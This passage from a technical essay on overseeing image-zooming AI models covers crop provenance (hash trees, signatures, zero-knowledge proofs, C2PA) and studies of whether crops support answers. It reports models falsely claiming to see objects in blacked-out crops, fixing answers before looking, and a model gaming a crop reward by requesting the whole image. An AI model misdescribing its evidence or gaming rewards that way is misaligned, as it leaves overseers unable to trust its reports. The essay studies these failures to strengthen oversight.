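| Enlargement by repeating pixels | keeps every original value | factor |
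| Enlargement by interpolation | adds in-between values calculated from neighbouring pixels | method and factor |
| Sharpening | exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels | method and strength |
| Recompression | may discard fine detail and add faint false edges | format and quality setting |
| Drawn marks | hide the pixels underneath | position of each mark |
| Learned upscaling | may invent letters, digits or texture | model, version and settings |

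Interpolation is fairly harmless. Between pixels with brightness 40 and 200, it might insert one of 120. Sharpening needs more care. A common method compares a pixel's brightness p with the average m of its surroundings and, at strength a, replaces it with:

p + a(p − m)

At strength 2, a pixel of brightness 100 drops to 80 if its surroundings average 110. This triples its difference from the surroundings, so a faint scratch on the dial could look like a printed mark.

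JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine variation within each, which can blur a small digit or leave ripples beside it. Saving the crop in a lossless format such as PNG avoids further damage. Some compression methods can also replace one digit with another. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that Xerox office machines were doing this to scanned documents. Their compression reused one stored shape for characters that looked alike, so the wrong digits appeared sharp.

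Learned upscaling comes closest to drawing, because an upscaler trained on many pairs of small and large images predicts what a larger version would look like. *TGSR* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers upscalers based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It attributes false text either to the upscaler's expectations overriding weak evidence in the input or to a font, script or layout unlike anything in the upscaler's training data.

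One upscaling method looks for text that is likely to come out wrong while the upscaler is still working, and steers those areas towards a plainer enlargement, so the doubtful text stays blurred while the rest of the picture becomes sharp. This raised the precision of text recognition by up to 17.68 points. An overseer is better off with an unreadable serial number than with a clear one that may be false. However, the method still depends on a detector that can miss some of the doubtful text.

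The record serves a different purpose for learned upscaling than for other processing. An auditor who knows that a tool enlarged the crop fourfold by repeating pixels can reverse the step and recover the original values. Rerunning a learned upscaler with the same version and settings may produce the same invented digit again, which shows where the digit came from but not whether it is on the gauge.

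The tool should always supply the unprocessed crop, with any enlarged or marked version beside it and labelled as processed. The overseer can then use the processed version to find a detail and the unprocessed crop to judge it. If a digit is legible only after learned upscaling, the overseer should treat it as illegible.

### Verified quotations

Software that checks quotations does for text much what a trusted crop tool does for images. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studied judges who had to answer questions about a long story they could not read. Debaters who had the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. They were people in the first study and language models in the second. Software compared each quotation with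 the story and marked exact matches, so the judge knew those words were in the story. A debate game from 2018 gave its judge a similar guarantee for individual pixels.

The mark guarantees that the quotation appears word for word in the story. The check is a mechanical comparison, so the judge does not have to trust the debater who offers the quotation. An unmarked quotation may still be an accurate paraphrase, or may differ from the source only by a comma.

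Suppose a maintenance report on the panel says, "The display suggests that pump A's pressure is too high, but its gauge is disconnected." A debater could quote "pump A's pressure is too high" and receive the mark. The judge would reach the wrong conclusion even though every quoted word is genuine. The mark also doesn't show who is speaking, whether the statement is a joke or a lie, or whether a later page corrects it.

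Michael and colleagues tested an arrangement called consultancy, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was correct half the time and chose all the quotations. Judges reached the right answer in 74% of cases, so they were still wrong about a quarter of the time even though the quotations were genuine. Michael and colleagues did not compare marked quotations with unmarked ones, so their results can't show how much the mark helped.

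A very short quotation or a very small crop can match more than one place in its source. The word "disconnected" might occur several times in a long report, so quoting it alone would not show which gauge it referred to. A crop a few pixels wide could likewise match many places on a metal panel. A crop of the whole gauge is very unlikely to match anywhere else by accident, and its coordinates give the overseer the location it is supposed to show. Quotations need a similar reference, such as a page and line number, so that a judge who is later allowed to see more of the document can read the surrounding words.

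## Proving that a crop comes from the original image

A crop tool only helps an overseer who trusts the people running it. Suppose a repair contractor photographs the panel, runs the model and sends an insurer a crop showing pump A's needle in the red. The contractor gets paid for the repair if the pressure is too high, and it controls the photograph, the tool and the log. Privacy rules bar the insurer from seeing the full photograph, so the insurer needs another way to check the crop.

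### Cutting the rectangle again

The simplest solution is to give the original to someone the insurer trusts, such as an independent auditor. The auditor cuts the rectangle (1648, 900, 1848, 1020) again, compares all 24,000 pixels with the crop, and tells the insurer only whether they match. In *ZK-IMG*, Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) point out that anyone allowed to see the original can repeat an edit without special cryptography. They timed five edits that need more computation than a crop, such as changing the contrast, on images of 1280 by 720 pixels, and each took between 8 and 78 milliseconds. A crop only copies pixels, so it should be at least as fast.

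The crop should exactly match a region of the original, because allowing for the small changes that JPEG compression makes would let a forger make small changes too. The auditor should therefore require a lossless crop and open the original with the same software the contractor used, because two programs can decode the same JPEG to slightly different pixel values.

An auditor who can't check every crop can check a random sample. Re-cutting one crop in 20 gives a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 forgeries, but only a 5% chance of catching a lone forgery. Sampling therefore deters routine forgery, but a crop that decides an expensive claim should be checked individually.

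All of this assumes that the auditor receives the right photograph. A contractor who has time to edit the file before handing it over can make the original match the crop.

### Committing to the photograph tile by tile

A hash is a short code that identifies a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the contractor sends the insurer the photograph's hash before the model answers, the insurer can detect whether the contractor later substitutes an edited photograph.

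To check that hash, however, someone needs the whole file. A hash tree removes this requirement by letting the insurer check a small part of the photograph. Software builds the tree as follows:

1. It divides the photograph into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, with smaller ones along the right and bottom edges. The panel photograph needs 63 columns and 47 rows, or 2,961 tiles.
2. It hashes each tile, then adds blank entries to bring the number of hashes up to 4,096, the next power of two.
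3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
4. It repeats step 3 until one hash remains. This takes 12 rounds, so the tree is 12 levels deep.

The last hash is the root. It is only 32 bytes long, but it depends on every pixel in the photograph. With H as the hash function, the two calculations are:

- tile hash = H(image identifier, column, row, random value, pixels)
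- parent hash = H(left hash, right hash)

The contractor sends the root to the insurer before the model answers, and later sends the eight tiles that the gauge crop touches, along with the random value for each. The insurer hashes a tile, hashes the result together with the neighbouring hash that the contractor supplies, and continues up the tree. If the final result equals the root, the tile is genuine. A needle drawn in afterwards would change the tile's hash and every hash above it.

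Each tile needs at most 12 supplied hashes of 32 bytes, so eight tiles need at most 3,072 bytes. The total is actually smaller because the insurer can calculate some hashes from the tiles it already has. If the software numbers the tiles row by row, 16 supplied hashes (512 bytes) are enough for all eight. When the overseer is a model, ordinary software should do this arithmetic and put the result in the model's text input.

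*HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) gives the two standard requirements for a commitment, which must be binding, so that nobody can later open it to different contents, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about those contents. Whether a tile tree meets both requirements depends on what each tile's hash includes besides the pixels.

The stated position prevents the contractor from presenting a tile of pump B's gauge as part of pump A's. The tile's route up the tree also implies a position, since the tile's hash is on either the left or the right at each level. The insurer's software should check that the two positions agree. The tree has 1,135 spare entries, and a dishonest contractor could fill some of them with a second version of the gauge, labelled with the same columns and rows but with its needle in the green. Software that checked only the label would accept either version.

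The image identifier distinguishes this photograph from others of the same panel. Last month's photograph may show the same gauge in the same place, and a contractor might combine the roots of many photographs under a single root to save effort. Without the identifier, last month's tile could then pass as this month's.

The random value protects the tiles that the insurer isn't supposed to see. The 16 supplied hashes include the hash of the tile immediately to the left of the gauge. If that tile could contain only a few things, such as "paid" or "overdue" on a customer screen, then without the random value the insurer could draw each version, hash it and see which one matched. Camera noise makes this difficult with a photograph, but it could be easy with a screenshot. A fresh 32-byte random value for each tile prevents this, because the insurer would have to guess that value as well.

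The main disadvantage of tiles is that the contractor has to reveal them whole. The eight tiles cover 256 by 128 pixels, including a strip 48 pixels wide to the left of the requested crop. With tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, the revealed area would shrink to 208 by 128, but the insurer would have to check 104 tiles in a tree 16 levels deep.

### Signatures that survive cropping

A hash tree works only if the insurer receives the root in time. A camera could instead digitally sign the photograph as it takes it, using a private key that only the camera holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But an ordinary signature covers the whole file, so it no longer matches once someone crops the image.

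Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues (2025), in *JPEGs Just Got Snipped*, designed a signature that remains valid after cropping:

1. The camera divides the photograph into blocks and chooses a fresh private key k for this photograph alone. The matching public key is pk = k·P, where P is a fixed, public point on an elliptic curve.
2. It signs every block separately. The signature of the block in row i and column j, with pixels xᵢⱼ, is Sᵢⱼ = k·H(i, j, xᵢⱼ). Here H is a hash function whose output is a point on a curve.
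3. With its permanent private key, it signs the photograph's width, height and pk.
4. Whoever crops the photograph keeps the signature from step 3, adds together the block signatures inside the crop, and discards the rest.

The contractor can carry out step 4 without knowing any private key. To check the combined signature S, the insurer uses a pairing, a function e of two curve points that lets a multiplier move from one point to the other, so that e(k·A, P) = e(A, k·P). Multiplying over all the blocks in the crop gives:

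e(S, P) = ∏ e(k·H(i, j, xᵢⱼ), P) = ∏ e(H(i, j, xᵢⱼ), pk)

The insurer can calculate the right-hand side from the crop's pixels, their positions and pk. If the contractor has changed a pixel, the two sides will differ, and the contractor can't produce a matching signature without k.

Using a new key for each photograph serves the same purpose as the image identifier in the tile tree. If the camera reused one key, the contractor could replace a block with the block from the same position in last month's picture. Signing the row and column prevents the contractor from moving blocks within a photograph. Random values are unnecessary because the insurer never receives a hash or signature of an individual hidden block. The insurer also learns the size of the original from step 3, so nobody can present the crop as the whole photograph.

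The combined signature is the same size whether the crop contains one block or thousands, whereas in an older scheme by Johnson and colleagues, each block in the crop keeps its own signature. The full photograph's signature is still large in the newer scheme. With JPEG's standard 8-by-8-pixel blocks, the panel needs 187,500 block signatures, nearly 4 MB at about 20 bytes each, but the camera has to send them only once.

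The edges of a crop must line up with the edges of blocks. The gauge crop starts at row 900, which is not a multiple of 8, so it would have to grow from 120 rows to 128. With blocks of 48 by 48 pixels, the smallest valid crop would be 240 by 192 pixels, almost twice the requested area.

Perazzo and colleagues tested file sizes on three JPEGs of 250 KB, 1 MB and 5 MB, each cropped to its top-left quarter. Their scheme produced smaller files than the older one when blocks were small. The advantage became negligible at blocks of 48 by 48 pixels for the two smaller images, and lasted only up to 16 by 16 for the largest. They did not measure running time. Their formula uses one pairing per block, but all the blocks share the same public key, so software could add the hashed blocks together first and compute just two pairings.

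The prototype isn't ready for use against a determined forger. Its security level is 80 bits, below the 128 that current systems usually aim for, and larger keys would make the signatures larger. Recompressing the crop also invalidates its signature. Perazzo and colleagues describe a compact signature that survives both cropping and compression as an open problem.

### Proving a crop while hiding the rest

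A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The contractor could use one to prove that it has a photograph with a valid camera signature and that the crop exactly matches the stated rectangle of that photograph. The insurer sees the crop, the rectangle and the proof, but nothing else from the photograph, not even the rest of a tile.

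To make such a proof, software turns the calculation into a large system of equations that hold only if every step was correct. It then produces a short certificate showing that it has values satisfying all of them. The equations for the crop are simple, since each pixel must equal the one at the corresponding place in the original. Linking the crop to a signed file is much harder because the proof must also cover the file's hash, which depends on all the hidden pixels.

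Kang and colleagues timed proofs that a crop comes from the original image. They used a server with 64 virtual processor cores and cropped an image from 1280 by 720 pixels to 720 by 480.

| | Without hashing the original | With hashing |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 7.8 seconds | 328.2 seconds |
| Time to verify | 6.1 milliseconds | 6.9 milliseconds |
| Peak memory | 1.72 GB | 70.7 GB |
| Proof size | 7,040 bytes | 3,040 bytes |

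The proof that takes less computation is little use to the insurer because it isn't tied to any particular file. The full version also needs a key specific to the edit, which took another 246 seconds to generate. Users can share a key for a common edit, such as resizing to a standard format, but a model that crops a different rectangle each time would probably need a new key for each crop.

Even so, Kang and colleagues took only 2.74 seconds to prove a contrast change on a small image of 128 by 128 pixels, while an earlier system, PhotoProof, took 306 seconds on roughly comparable hardware.

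The panel photograph has 13 times as many pixels as their test image. Greiner and colleagues compared four newer systems on a laptop with 36 GB of memory, including their own HyperVerITAS and its predecessor, VerITAS. The other two are VIMz, which proves an edit in small steps to save memory, and TilesProof-MT, from Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues, which divides the image into tiles and proves each separately. The table gives the results of the comparison for cropping away half of a 16.8-million-pixel image, the smallest size tested that could hold the panel photograph.

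| System | Time to prove | Time to verify | Peak memory while proving | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 2.2 minutes | 33 seconds | 26.3 GB | 271 MB |
| TilesProof-MT | 15 minutes | 148 seconds | 3.1 GB | 64 kB |
| VIMz | 59 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 5.0 GB | 11 kB |
| VerITAS | out of memory | – | – | – |

HyperVerITAS takes the contractor the least time, but in this version its proof is more than seven times the size of the uncompressed panel photograph. VIMz is much less work for the insurer but takes the contractor nearly an hour. A crop as small as the gauge should be faster to verify with HyperVerITAS or TilesProof-MT, because their checking time grows with the size of the crop. The contractor would save much less time, because the proof still has to account for every pixel of the original.

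These systems also need a signature made with a suitable hash function. Greiner and colleagues consider it impractical to prove a SHA-256 hash of a large image, so their camera version uses a different hash function. Manufacturers would have to add this function to cameras, and photographs already signed using only SHA-256 would not work.

Some proof systems require trust in whoever runs their setup, because the setup uses secret random numbers and anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. If the contractor ran the setup, the insurer would have little reason to accept its proofs. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) compares three systems on a simple statement about where someone took a photograph. Groth16 made the smallest proofs but needed a new setup for every kind of statement. PLONK could reuse one setup and took 0.22 seconds to verify.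 Bulletproofs needed no setup but took about 1.5 seconds to verify.

For a plain crop, tile commitments are usually the better choice. They require 512 bytes of hashes and take a fraction of a second, and smaller tiles can limit how much they reveal outside the crop. A zero-knowledge proof is worth using if the contractor can't disclose even a narrow margin around the crop, or if the insurer may see only a blurred or resized version, which a tile hash can't verify.

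### What C2PA records about a crop

The most widely used system for recording an image's history relies on signed statements instead of proofs. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard. Awan and Collomosse list Leica, Nikon and Canon cameras, Google's Pixel phones, Adobe Photoshop, Gemini and ChatGPT among the products that support it.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how a camera attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a photograph. The manifest contains information such as the camera used, and hashes that tie it to the image. When an editing program crops the photograph, those hashes no longer match, so the program writes and signs a new manifest. The new manifest can refer to the original as an "ingredient" and list what the program did.

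The standard's action for cropping is c2pa.cropped. A code library for the standard, docs.rs' *s2pa 0.1.0*, defines it as the removal of areas of an image's "editorial" content. ImageKit's *Content Credentials (C2PA)* describes how the company's commercial image service crops or resizes a picture, records the edits and signs the result itself. If a manifest contains only the name of the action, the insurer learns that someone cropped the photograph but not where, so a developer should add the coordinates.

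C2PA bases trust on the identity of the signer. A valid manifest shows that a particular signer made these statements about this file and that nobody has changed the file or the statements since, but not that the statements are true. The contractor's software could draw a gauge, record it as a crop of the panel photograph and sign the manifest, and the signature would still be valid. Perazzo and colleagues also criticize the standard for assuming an honest editor.

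The overseer also has to trust whoever decides which signers count. C2PA keeps a list of organisations that issue certificates to signers, and any such organisation can join if it meets the published requirements (C2PA, 2025). This makes it harder to sign under a false name, but it doesn't establish that each crop is genuine. Signing keys can also leak. Kang and colleagues warn that a government could force people to hand over the keys they use to sign edits, whereas a camera maker can discard its copies after manufacture.

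A C2PA record of a crop therefore gives the insurer about as much evidence as the log of a crop tool that the contractor runs, except that the record carries the contractor's name, which could matter in a later dispute. The insurer can infer little from a missing record, because many online platforms strip C2PA data from the images they host.

Manifests can also reveal too much. A camera's manifest may contain a thumbnail of the whole photograph, which could show the worker's face even though the crop was meant to leave it out. C2PA lets someone remove a statement while leaving its hash in the signed record, so a reader can tell that something is missing.

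If the camera signed the root of a tile tree when it took the photograph, the insurer could check the gauge tiles against that root and would have to trust only the camera, not the contractor.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If the gauge tiles match the root, the insurer knows that these pixels come from the stated place in the committed file. Whether the insurer can also tell that the model was asked about this file depends on when it received the root. If the root arrives with the crop, the contractor could have moved the needle in the photograph and then built a valid tree from the edited version. A zero-knowledge proof has the same weakness if the contractor supplies the hash afterwards.

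The insurer should accept only one root per question and record it with the question before the model runs. A contractor that could send several roots, even early, could commit to one photograph with the needle in the red and another with it in the green, then open whichever suits it. The contractor might still show the model a different photograph, but any crop it offers in support of the answer would have to come from the committed one.

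A camera's signature makes such editing harder, but it can't guarantee that the scene was real. Kang and colleagues note that someone could stage a scene, or point a signing camera at a fake image. They suggest signed depth measurements as a possible remedy. These might well expose a flat print of the panel, but they would not help if the contractor had raised the pressure for a minute before taking the photograph.

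The contractor still chooses which rectangle to crop, so a crop that ends just short of the tag about the disconnected gauge would pass all these checks.

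## Whether the crop supports the answer and whether the model used it

Suppose the overseer of the pump question has an authentic crop that shows pump A's gauge, its label and a needle in the red zone. The overseer can check whether the crop justifies the answer that pump A's pressure is too high, but can't tell from it whether the model got its answer from those pixels. The model also had the whole photograph and might have settled on an answer before it zoomed.

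A crop can support an answer that the model reached without using it. A model can also rely on a crop that doesn't justify its answer, such as a crop of an unlabelled dial that the model assumed belonged to pump A. Researchers test whether a crop supports an answer by showing the crop to a judge who can't see the rest of the image. They test whether the model used the crop by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes.

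### Answering from the crop alone

Liu and colleagues designed two tests of support, both with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. In the sufficiency test, the judge receives the question, the crops and their coordinates, but not the full image or the model's answer. It is told not to use outside knowledge and to reply "I don't know" if it can't answer from what it has. The crops are sufficient if the judge's answer is correct.

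In the relevance test, the judge also sees the model's answer and decides whether the crops support every claim in it. One example in the judge's instructions is a crop of clothes on a floor, offered as evidence that someone changed clothes for work. The judge should answer no, because the crop shows neither a person nor anything about work.

A crop of the dial alone would fail both tests, since nothing ties the dial to pump A. A crop that included the label would pass the relevance test, but it would fail the sufficiency test if a tag outside the crop marked the gauge as disconnected, because the judge would make the same mistake as the model. Only someone who knows the correct answer can detect that failure. An overseer who doesn't know it can only check whether an independent reading of the crop agrees with the model.

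The table gives results for V\*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in high-resolution images. It includes only questions on which the models zoomed. Pixel-Reasoner, like DeepEyes, is an open model with a zoom tool. Liu and colleagues trained the third model to produce sufficient crops, using a method they call SCCM (sufficient-component cause model).

| Model | Correct answers | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops | Sufficient, one object | Sufficient, relation between objects |
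|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.0% | 50.0% | 59.4% | 85.4% | 19.4% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.4% | 26.2% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| SCCM model | 91.1% | 61.3% | 75.9% | 89.6% | 55.3% |

Pixel-Reasoner answered 87.4% of the questions correctly, but the judge could answer only 41.0% from its crops. So on at least 46% of the questions, Pixel-Reasoner was right but the judge could not have confirmed its answer from the crops.

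DeepEyes did well on questions about one object and badly on questions about how two objects relate. It typically made a single crop, which covered 0.7% of the image on average. A crop that small may show one object clearly but will often miss the other. On the panel, it could show pump A's gauge reading but not whether that reading is higher than pump B's.

People who labelled the same V\* responses agreed with GPT-4o 90.8% of the time on whether the crops were sufficient. They disagreed with it more often on relations between objects, where GPT-4o judged 55.3% of the SCCM model's crops sufficient and people only 38.2%. When Liu and colleagues made GPT-4o's output slightly more random, Pixel-Reasoner's score rose from 41.0% to 52.5%, but the three models kept the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

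### Rewarding sufficient crops

The usual training reward depends on whether the answer is correct and properly formatted, sometimes with a bonus for zooming. Liu and colleagues added a term for the quality of the crops:

reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × s × m

Here s is 1 if a second model can answer correctly from the crops alone and 0 if it can't. The other factor, m, rewards small crops. During training, the model writes eight responses to each question, and m is the average number of image tokens in the eight responses' crops divided by the number in the crops of the response being scored, capped at 2.

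If the average is 1,000 tokens, a response with a sufficient crop of 500 tokens has an m of 2 and earns a bonus of 1. A sufficient crop of 2,000 tokens earns 0.25. Because the two factors are multiplied, an insufficient crop, such as a patch of blank metal, earns nothing however small it is.

Without m in the reward, the model learned to request the whole image, usually twice. Its crops on V\* totaled 1.99 times the area of the original, compared with 0.04 times with m. Enlarging a crop never removes evidence from it, so requesting the whole image is an easy way to pass a sufficiency test. Doing so would also defeat a privacy rule that allows the overseer only part of the photograph.

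Liu and colleagues trained other versions from the same starting point. With rewards for accuracy and format only, 28.8% of crops on V\* were sufficient. Adding a bonus to encourage zooming reduced this to 7.9%. The released Pixel-Reasoner model was trained with the same kind of bonus and reached 41.0%. Rewarding zooming therefore doesn't always cause such a severe drop, but it doesn't guarantee useful crops.

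The version that requested whole images can also be used to compare small crops with the full picture as evidence for a judge. The next table includes HR-Bench, a benchmark with larger images than most, in 4K and 8K versions.

| Questions | Sufficient, SCCM model's small crops | Sufficient, whole-image crops |
|---|---|---|
| V\*, one object | 89.6% | 59.1% |
| V\*, relation between objects | 55.3% | 56.6% |
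| HR-Bench 4K, one object | 70.5% | 56.0% |
| HR-Bench 4K, several objects | 32.3% | 61.3% |
| HR-Bench 8K, one object | 65.0% | 49.3% |
| HR-Bench 8K, several objects | 24.2% | 58.0% |

For questions about one object, small crops were much better evidence than the whole image, presumably because GPT-4o misses small details in a large picture. For questions about several objects on HR-Bench, the whole image was far better. The size penalty probably contributes to this result, because m counts the tokens in all the crops together, which discourages adding a second crop as well as enlarging the first. The SCCM model ended up producing about one crop per question. An overseer who has to compare two gauges should ask for a crop of each, plus a wider one that shows which is which.

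### Coverage and tightness

Another way to assess a crop is to compare it with a rectangle that people have drawn around the necessary evidence. Li and colleagues did this for their 200 images, using two fractions:

- coverage = area of overlap ÷ area of the evidence
- tightness = area of overlap ÷ area of the crop

Suppose the evidence is pump A's gauge, which measures 200 by 120 pixels. A crop of 400 by 240 pixels around it has a coverage of 1 and a tightness of 0.25. A patch of 50 by 30 pixels inside the dial has a tightness of 1 but a coverage of 0.06, and an overseer probably couldn't read the gauge from it.

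Li and colleagues take the larger fraction and count the crop as well placed if that fraction exceeds 0.5. Both of these crops would pass, and so would the entire photograph. Their figures therefore measure whether a model cropped roughly the right place, and probably overstate how many crops an overseer could use.

The table covers questions that required reasoning as well as perception. Its percentages are shares of the questions on which each model zoomed.

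| Model | Correct, crop well placed | Correct, crop misplaced | Wrong, crop well placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 27% | 33% | 13% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 40% | 23% | 23% |
| Mini-o3 | 47% | 11% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 54% | 18% | 13% |

More than half of DeepEyes's correct answers came with a misplaced crop, as did about a quarter of Qwen3-VL-32B's. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B did no better than the 32B model. An overseer shown a misplaced crop might reject a correct answer, or accept it only because the explanation sounded convincing.

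An overseer can help most when the crop is well placed but the answer is wrong. In one case, Pixel-Reasoner cropped the right child but reported that the child was sitting, and anyone who looked at the crop could have seen that the child was standing.

The Qwen3-VL models tended to make crops larger than the evidence, while DeepEyes cropped more tightly and answered fewer of the reasoning questions correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that training models to draw the tightest possible box may be counterproductive. Their conclusion fits the HR-Bench results on questions about several objects, although the models differ in many other ways.

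Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 but could report only their accuracy, because they had no access to the crops that closed models make internally. o3 scored 71% on perception questions and 69% on reasoning questions, but these scores don't show which regions it cropped. Most of the other evidence comes from small open models. DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV all build on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and their error rates may not apply to current frontier systems. Developers of closed models could run the same tests on their own logs.

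### Replacing the crop

To measure whether models used their crops, Liu and colleagues altered either the crops or the accompanying text, then had the model give its final answer. In one run, they replaced each crop with another part of the image that barely overlapped it. In a separate run, they left the crops alone and had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the model's reasoning, such as the wrong colour for an object.

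| Model | Change in V\* accuracy, wrong crop | Change in V\* accuracy, mistake in text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 points | −13.1 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 points | −8.2 points |
| SCCM model | −3.7 points | −17.8 points |

The loss of 1.1 points amounts to two fewer correct answers out of 191 questions. The published significance value implies that four of DeepEyes's answers changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the relevant object, had similarly small effects on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner.

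The comparison between crops and text is not quite fair, because the inserted mistake points to a particular wrong answer, while a crop from the wrong place only lacks the right one. A doctored crop that showed the object in the wrong colour would be a closer match to the inserted mistake. The models also still had the original image and could read the answer there. If the text that Liu and colleagues kept already described the first crop, a model could repeat that description.

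These objections make it hard to say how much of a crop's content a model takes in, but the final answers clearly depended very little on having the right crop. Even for the SCCM model, whose V\* crops were sufficient for the judge three-quarters of the time, replacing the crops made only seven of its 191 answers wrong.

### What models claim to see

Zhao and colleagues replaced models' first crops with other images, some of them plain black, and used a judge model to decide whether the text that followed described the object in question as visible. When the replacement was black, the judge found that DeepEyes's text did so in 98.0% of cases, Pixel-Reasoner's in 95.1% and CodeV's in none.

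An overseer can measure how strongly such a claim supports the object's presence by dividing the rate at which the model makes the claim when the object is visible by the rate when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means the claim carries no information. The table gives this ratio for the replaced crops and for the models' own crops. FaithTwI is a model that Zhao and colleagues trained to describe crops more accurately.

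| Model | Claims to see object when visible | Claims to see object when absent | Ratio, replaced crops | Ratio, model's own crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.4% | 98.8% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 97.7% | 56.9% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| CodeV | 12.1% | 0.7% | 17 | 1.5 |
| FaithTwI | 91.3% | 2.2% | 42 | 5.2 |

CodeV's rare claims to see an object look trustworthy on the replaced crops. But on its own crops, which an overseer would receive, they are only slightly better evidence than the other models' claims. FaithTwI's ratio also falls sharply, but only 22 of its own crops missed the object, so the figure of 5.2 is very uncertain.

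Human annotators checked a sample of these results and agreed with the judge on 95.6% of the responses to replaced images, so errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the false claims.

### How training produces false claims

Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model at intervals. Its accuracy on V\* without the zoom tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Over the same period, its rate of false claims to see an object rose from 51.7% to 100% and its rate of false denials fell from 24.6% to zero, so by the end it claimed to see the object in every first crop.

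They suggest that this happens because many training questions don't require a closer look. If the model can answer from the full image, it earns the reward whatever it writes about the crop. As the model improves, it can answer more questions from the full image, so training does less to correct false descriptions. This explanation is plausible, but the two trends appearing together in one training run do not establish it.

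DeepEyes usually answers before it sees a crop, which may also contribute. Asked about the colour of a cart, it wrote that the cart was green, chose that option, and only then requested a crop. It stated or clearly implied an answer before seeing the first crop on 88.0% of V\* questions, and kept that answer in 95.2% of those cases, or about 84% of all questions.

Pixel-Reasoner did this on only 21.8% of questions and CodeV on 8.2%, so their errors must have other causes. CodeV's errors also show that rewarding a model for zooming into the right place doesn't necessarily teach it to recognise what is there.

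### Training on questions that need a crop

If the trouble comes from questions that don't need a crop, one remedy is to leave them out. Zhao and colleagues built a collection of questions about objects no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, with the location of each object recorded. They used a question for training only if it met this condition:

accuracy with the image and the correct crop − accuracy with the image alone ≥ a fixed threshold

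They measured both accuracies on the current model during training, so a question could drop out once the model no longer needed the crop. About 23% of the questions they checked passed. They also gave the model a small reward for answering without zooming when it could do so reliably. In some images they hid the evidence, and the correct response was that the answer could not be determined.

Before this stage, the model was trained on 1,000 worked examples. In some of them, the first crop missed the object, and the next steps were to recognize the miss and zoom in elsewhere.

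The resulting model, FaithTwI, correctly reported whether the object was visible in 94.5% of replaced crops, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes. When a crop showed the wrong region, FaithTwI identified the error and zoomed again 92.4% of the time. Its accuracy on HR-Bench 8K was 77.3% with the zoom tool and 71.5% without, so its crops contributed to its answers. It still inferred an answer before the first crop on 20.4% of V\* questions.

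Most of the improvement in describing crops seems to come from the worked examples, although the paper credits the selection of training questions. Without the selection and the extra reward, the model still judged 91.9% of replaced crops correctly. Without the worked examples, it judged only 51.9% correctly and said the object was visible in 96.3% of crops that lacked it. The examples taught the model to say whether the object was visible, which is what the test measures. Selection and the extra reward mattered more for answering questions, since removing both cut accuracy on HR-Bench 8K to 71.9%.

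### Redundant crops

Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *R²*, estimated how many questions need a crop. They had Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, answer the questions in seven benchmarks several times with and without zooming. Zooming clearly helped on at most 12.44% of the questions in any benchmark. On V\*, the model reliably answered 62.8% of questions either way. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues' replacements had so little effect, since a wrong crop does little harm if the model can read the answer from the original image.

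To find out whether a particular crop influenced what the model wrote next, Zhao, Wang and Yang calculate:

d = ℓ(text | actual crop) − average ℓ(text | other crops)

The text is the passage that the model wrote after the crop, and ℓ is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of that passage. The other crops are the same size and come from random places in the same image. The calculation has three steps:

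1. Keep the passage exactly as the model wrote it, and compute how probable it was given the actual crop.
2. Substitute each of the other crops in turn and compute how probable the same passage would have been.
3. Subtract the average of the second set of values from the first.

If d is close to zero, the model would have been about as likely to write the passage after seeing any other part of the image. If d is 0.1, the actual crop made each token about 10% more likely on average. A high value doesn't mean the passage is true, because a model can depend heavily on a crop it misreads. The calculation requires the model's internal probabilities, which an outside overseer often won't have.

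Zhao, Wang and Yang used d in training to penalise crops that made little difference. The model averaged 0.99 zoom requests per question with the penalty and 1.13 with the same training without it, while accuracy stayed at about 68%. When they treated every crop as redundant, zooming fell much further, but accuracy on the questions that benefit from zooming was 70.7%, compared with 77.2% under the selective penalty.

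A model that can read pump A's gauge in the full photograph doesn't need to zoom in, but an overseer who can't see the photograph still needs the crop. Training a model to zoom less could therefore leave the overseer with less evidence, even if the model's answers stay just as good.

A developer can avoid this by asking for evidence separately, after the model has answered. The model then lists the rectangles that someone without the photograph would need, and a trusted tool crops them. These crops don't show how the model reached its answer, but the overseer may not need to know. If they show pump A's label, the needle and a working connection, the answer is right even if the model guessed.

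Whether the model relied on the crop matters more when the overseer has to trust the model about something they can't check, such as a digit too small to read. It also matters to an auditor who wants to predict how the model will do on the next photograph, because a model that guessed correctly this time may not do so again.

### Overseers that do not look

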